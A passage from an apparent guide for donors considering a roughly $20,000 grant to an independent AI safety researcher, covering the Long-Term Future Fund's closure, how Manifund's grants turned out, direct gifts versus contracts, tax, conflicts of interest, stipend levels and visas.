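A researcher can also look for a fiscal sponsor directly. This suits a donor who wants to back a specific project and is willing to wait while the sponsor assesses it. But for a single grant of $20,000, finding a sponsor and negotiating an agreement may be more work than applying to a fund. Some funders have arranged sponsorship for their grantees. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an earlier grant round that used Hack Club Bank as the sponsor for successful applicants who needed one.

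### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

For years, independent researchers usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, another pooled fund at CEA. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when it closed. In its busiest period, between January 2022 and April 2023, it paid out 327 grants, accepted 37% of applications and had a median response time of 29 days, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. In 2025 it made only 20 grants.

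Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, gave several reasons for closing it. The managers thought their other work would do more good, and many other funders had entered the field. Parikh also wrote that some of the most exciting grants were legally complex, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. Many of these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA, so Parikh had started to limit what the fund would consider.

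Charities can still fund individuals. Parikh wrote that most of the fund's grants "sat comfortably within what CEA can do", and called CEA's caution reasonable, though not a trade-off Parikh personally wanted to make. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts applications from individuals, and CEA is working on ways to handle unusual cases more easily. But a charity's costs for making a $20,000 grant to one person can be high relative to the grant, which helps explain why many large funders don't make such grants.

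The closure also shows that donors to a pooled fund give up control over how their money is spent. The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to spend roughly $2.8 million on existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the other $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Donors had no vote, but the managers tried to respect their intentions, and kept control of most of the money because donors had trusted them in particular.

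### How well the grants turn out

Manifund's boldest claim for its own results concerns Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave it $143,000 for what began as a six-month project. It later merged into Resolution, an AI safety organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this as though Timaeus were a startup and the regrantors its first investors:

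- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from all its funders.
- Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
- $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
- At that rate of growth, the original $143,000 would now be worth about $7.6 million.

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting by then, so it concluded that this one grant had paid for the whole programme.

The calculation depends on some generous assumptions. Manifund considers a 20% share conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the share should be below about 14%, however, the grant no longer covers the programme's cost. The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. Manifund assumes funders buy the same share of the organisation each year. If that share were 20%, three more years of fundraising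 would cut the value of the regrantors' stake to about $3.9 million, well below $5.2 million.

An even bigger problem is that the calculation measures money raised, not research. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant shows that it expects good work from Resolution, not that the work has made AI safer. It's also unclear how much would have been lost without Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, credits the regrants with letting the group start months earlier, which is valuable but much less so than if the group wouldn't have existed without them.

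Manifund also chose the example itself, while raising money for the next round. In the same appeal, it describes other successes, some closer to the case of a single researcher. In 2023, $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. A $25,000 grant paid for six months of independent work by Joseph Bloom, who released a widely used software library and now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. These results are impressive for the money, but they provide little evidence about the typical grant.

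An outside review gives a better idea of the typical grant, though it is old. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
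| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40% and found it a little disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. If every grant that did at least as well as expected counts as a success, the rate is 48% (11 of 23 grants), or 65% of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge.

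The review was quick and relied mainly on internet searches. Sempere left out another five grants because of a possible conflict of interest. The sample included research but also projects such as a community centre in Moscow. The review also couldn't establish what the grantees would have done without the money. No comparable outside review of Manifund's regrants seems to exist.

Two of Sempere's observations are still useful to a donor choosing a researcher. People who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to succeed significantly more often. Some grantees who appeared to have produced nothing had work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a donor who sees no results online should ask before concluding that there are none.

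## Paying a researcher directly

Donors who pay a researcher directly give up the deduction, the charity's vetting and usually any employer match. In return, they can decide in an afternoon, without requiring an application or attaching conditions. Whether this is a good trade depends mainly on how well the donor knows the researcher's work.

### What a donor may know that a fund doesn't

The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs a grant programme called Emergent Ventures, describes his approach to giving as "person first". He looks for impressive people and largely trusts their sense of what is important. Supporters think this suits AI safety, where nobody can reliably predict which research will help. Staff at a large organisation tend to share assumptions, so funding several people who think differently makes a donor less dependent on any one set of assumptions.

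Some donors fund their friends directly. One has described offering several thousand dollars at a time, unasked, to friends who were short of money while doing important work. Some declined. Most of those who accepted later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, but only after spending years making their projects presentable. The donor calls this early funding "legibility arbitrage", because a friend who has already heard a two-hour explanation of a project can back it long before an institution would. The story is encouraging, but it is the donor's own account, and people this capable might have succeeded without the money.

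In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) adds that the best of the well-known opportunities have probably found funding already. Anything on a public list that still needs money may be there because professionals turned it down. A donor avoids this problem if they know that funders haven't heard of the researcher. Mowshowitz also favours unconditional grants to individuals, because constantly applying for money distracts people and pushes them towards work that looks good in an application. Anonymous donors fund Mowshowitz's own blog on these terms, so this evidence is first-hand but comes from someone who benefits from such grants.

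Levin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, listed four kinds of work that large funders leave to individual donors. Levin worked at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, but was writing in a personal capacity. The list covers more than research:

- **Work that is better off without a major funder, or without one paying for most of it.** A researcher who studies the conduct of AI companies or their donors might belong here.
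- **Work that major funders can't find, assess or fund in time.** Levin's examples include individual projects and career transitions, so this is the closest match for the researcher who needs $20,000.
- **Work where the law limits the size of donations**, such as political campaigns. Research has no such limit.
- **Areas that major funders have decided not to fund.** They may have overlooked something good, or they may have been right.

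Speed is a weaker reason to pay a researcher directly than it was in 2024, now that BlueDot decides on small grants in five days. But people who can assess researchers are still scarce. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, yet it closed a call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside its other work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom experts nominate. A donor who already understands a researcher's work therefore supplies judgement as well as money.

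EA Funds, which runs the Transformative AI Fund and is raising money, argues that most individuals would still do better to give through a fund. It says individuals tend to hear about visible projects, which need their money least, while a fund sees thousands of applications, learns what usually goes wrong and can make each payment more cheaply. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors who know the field may find better opportunities than a fund would.

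An anonymous donor called regrantorfan, whose gifts have ranged from tiny sums to millions of dollars, argued bluntly in June 2026 against choosing recipients yourself, comparing it to picking stocks with your savings. They warned that unlike bad investors, who lose money, bad donors can fund useless projects for years without noticing. Still, regrantorfan counts some personal picks among their most effective donations, made after years of learning about an area and with only a fraction of their budget. They also grant that AI safety has fewer funds to delegate to than global health does, and that those funds' records are harder to assess.

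Some supporters of direct giving think they can tell how promising a researcher is in under an hour. Sceptics reply that part-time donors can find a decent organisation much more easily than an exceptional person. Sempere's findings on the Long-Term Future Fund were mixed even though its managers assessed individuals seriously, which should make donors wary of judging someone in under an hour.

Knowing a good researcher is a reason to choose that person, but not necessarily to pay them directly, because the donor could recommend the same researcher through Manifund. Direct payment is justified only if it offers an advantage in speed, privacy, freedom from conditions or the tax treatment of a true gift.

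### Whether undeducted money is scarce

In 2026, some supporters of political advocacy argued that donors should give some of their money to groups that aren't charities. A 501(c)(3) charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) social welfare nonprofit can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible, so most foundations, donor-advised funds and matching schemes give these groups little or nothing. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000.

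Under this proposal, donors would give an advocacy group what a charitable gift would have cost them after tax. Someone with an income of $5 million who had planned to give $1 million to charity could deduct $975,000 of it and save $341,250. Giving $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would cost them the same as the $1 million charitable gift.

Only part of this argument applies to researchers, because charities can legally fund them and many do. But Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that many of the best grants go to recipients other than charities, including independent researchers and people changing careers, and that donors can't easily reach them from a donor-advised fund. Giving without a deduction is also useful for researchers whose grants can't be made public, or whose work is close enough to politics to worry a charity's lawyers.

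If undeducted money is scarce, that can also be a reason not to pay a researcher directly. A donor would do better to save it for a person or lobbying group that a charity can't support than to spend it on someone a charity would fund. It's unclear how scarce it is, though. Several advocacy groups that are 501(c)(3) charities are short of money too, which suggests that large funders' preferences may matter more than the tax code.

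### Whether researchers do worse work alone

Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has made grants through Manifund, expects most people to be significantly more productive in an organisation, where they can get mentorship. Independent research also suits a narrow group, because many people with families or established careers won't accept its uncertainty. A donor who looks only at researchers already working alone will miss these people.

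Defenders of independent research reply that organisations can steer people toward the wrong goals. Some researchers who join AI companies end up making the systems more capable, and some academics start chasing prestige. These defenders accept that many independents get nowhere, but say that independents and very small teams produce much of the best work. Both sides could be right, since Gleave describes the usual case and the reply is mostly about the best cases. A donor backing one person should worry about the usual case.

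A small payment can make a lone researcher less isolated. Gleave put $10,000 towards a move to Montreal, expecting it to let two people work in person on a new project for three months each. In a comment on Bensinger's *Ben Hoffman's donor recommendations* (2018), Ben Pace described buying people flights to places where they could work on interesting projects. Paying for a desk in a shared office might help some researchers more than paying another month's rent.

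### Money between friends

The donors best placed to spot an unknown researcher are often the researcher's friends or colleagues, whose judgement is the least independent. regrantorfan warns that people easily find objective-sounding reasons to think a friend's project is excellent. Levin agreed with a commenter who was nervous about mixing grants with social life, and suggested a strong penalty for any donation that does so. Levin proposed instead using professional knowledge to find promising work by people thousands of miles away.

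People may also stop talking to a donor normally. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor, created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could truthfully tell people that funding decisions were out of his hands. Donors known for giving money to people they meet socially will probably have this problem, though someone who makes one quiet gift may never have it.

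Gleave's public grant notes are a good model for disclosure. In one, Gleave mentioned having supervised the recipient's internship and still working with them on a paper. In another, Gleave noted that the recipient might spend part of the stipend on a desk at FAR.AI's shared office. Gleave added that the grant didn't depend on this and encouraged the recipient to consider other offices. Private donors have no grant committee to inform, but they should disclose any romantic, family, financial or work connection when they recommend the researcher to someone else. Donors who work at an AI company should check its conflict-of-interest rules before funding someone who evaluates its models.

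### Checking the researcher and other funders

Before paying, the donor should ask where the researcher has applied for funding and what the funders said. Asking a grantmaker can also help. regrantorfan made many of their best donations after asking professionals which projects they liked but couldn't fund because of urgency, publicity or a conflict of interest. The answer gives the donor an expert's opinion of the project and the reason it lacks funding.

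It's enough for the donor to know whether another funder would probably pay before the researcher runs out of money, without waiting until everyone else has refused. Mowshowitz objects to donors who insist on being the last resort, because this rewards people for leaving their most important work unfunded.

A researcher's past work is the best evidence about them. The donor should read something the researcher finished, then ask a former supervisor or collaborator what the researcher contributed and whether they would work with the researcher again. If the donor can't follow the technical work, they should pay someone who can to spend an hour or two reviewing it.

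Gleave's notes list the points in favour of a grant, the main reservations, how Gleave chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. A private donor could write the same things down before paying, since having the doubts in writing makes it easier to learn from the result. In one case, Gleave doubted that singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks, would help with safety. Gleave still funded an introduction to it because the applicant had studied the subject for a master's thesis and had taught extensively, and the grant was small.

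### Setting the amount

Stipends from recent fellowships are a reasonable guide to living costs. Anthropic and MATS, which runs a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, both publish theirs.

| Benchmark | Monthly stipend | How long $20,000 would last |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400 | 3.1 months |
| MATS extension of 6–12 months | $7,680 | 2.6 months |
| Junior independent researchers, from Gleave's older notes | $6,000–9,000 | 2.2–3.3 months |
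| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | About $16,700 | 1.2 months |

MATS also covers housing, meals and travel, so someone paying their own rent in Berkeley needs more than its stipend. But a true gift is untaxed, so to someone who would pay 25% tax on the stipend, a $20,000 gift is worth about four months of it. Stipend figures go out of date quickly. MATS was offering $5,000 a month for its autumn 2026 programme.

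Gleave thinks independent researchers should generally earn less than staff at research organisations. The grant for the introduction to singular learning theory was $10,530, or about six weeks' pay at an annual rate of $91,260. Gleave compared that rate with US PhD stipends of around $50,000 and salaries of at least $140,000 at one nonprofit.

Computing can cost more than the researcher's pay. MATS allows up to $16,000 a month for technical projects, and Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month per fellow. At those rates, $20,000 would cover little more than a month of computing and leave almost nothing for living expenses. Many projects need far less, so the donor should ask for an estimate that lists the models and the number of runs. The researcher may be able to get free credits or use a collaborator's machines.

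### Choosing a gift or payment for work

*Two (very different) kinds of donors* distinguishes patrons, who trust the person and don't need every purchase explained, from donors who expect a clear account of how the money was spent. Donors should work out which kind they are before paying. A patron can make a gift. Someone who would be angry if the researcher changed topic or took a month off should pay for work instead, or use a charity that can require reports.

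If the money is a gift, a short letter should say that the donor admires the researcher's work, wants nothing in return and won't ask for the money back. The letter has to be true, or the money may count as pay. If the money is payment for work, the donor and researcher need a contract that covers the task, fee, deadline, expenses and ownership of the results, and the researcher should set aside part of each payment for tax.

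A bank transfer leaves a clear record. Paying the whole gift at once gives the researcher the most security. Fixed monthly transfers may help with budgeting, as long as no payment depends on progress. The donor can also buy the researcher a flight or pay a computing bill directly, but these payments still count towards the annual gift tax limit.

### Visas and researchers abroad

A gift doesn't give anyone the right to live or work in a country. A researcher coming to the United States on a J-1 exchange visa needs an approved sponsor. A private donor can't be one, but MATS offers its fellows J-1 support. Foreign students already in the country may be limited to certain kinds of work, so a research contract could endanger their visa. An unconditional gift is safer, but calling a fee a gift won't help. Students should ask their university's international office before accepting paid work.

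A researcher who stays abroad usually avoids the American visa problem but may have fewer other options. Signpost News' *Applications open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* lists remote places only for eligible people in the US, the UK and Canada. Local tax law determines what the researcher keeps, and may treat gifts differently from US law. American donors still have to follow US gift tax rules, and sanctions prohibit payments to some countries and people. Transfer fees and exchange rates are worth comparing before sending $20,000.

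### When the money ends

The donor should say at the start whether the gift is a one-off, because if it is, the researcher needs to look for the next grant early. At the MATS rate, $20,000 lasts about three months, and the Transformative AI Fund's usual wait is six to eight weeks. The researcher would have to apply within about a month of receiving the gift, probably before having any results. A donor who wants to see what someone can do with uninterrupted time should consider funding six months or choosing a cheaper project.

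### How direct payments go wrong

| Problem | Early sign | What the donor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A gift turns into pay | The donor starts asking for drafts or progress reports | Stop asking, or agree a contract for any further money |
| The researcher depends on one donor | The researcher has no other applications open and rarely disagrees with the donor | Give a firm end date and introduce other funders |
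| A loan strains the friendship | The researcher avoids the donor or keeps apologising | Forgive the loan, after checking the tax consequences |
| Two funders pay for the same months | Another grant arrives with the same dates and budget | Suggest extending the project, and tell the other funder |
| The researcher has no public record of support | New funders have never heard of the work | Write a reference that they can share |

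The donor who supported friends advises against loans altogether. Lenders often hand over money they can't afford to lose, whereas people making a gift know the money is gone. When one friend offered to repay a gift years later, the donor told them to help someone else instead.

The same donor advises telling nobody about the gift, because friends don't want acquaintances to know they were short of money. But secrecy can hurt the researcher's career. Manifund believes that public comments from two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A private donor can give the researcher some of this benefit by publicly praising the research without mentioning the researcher's finances. If the praise is meant to persuade another funder, the donor should ask the researcher's permission to tell that funder about the gift.
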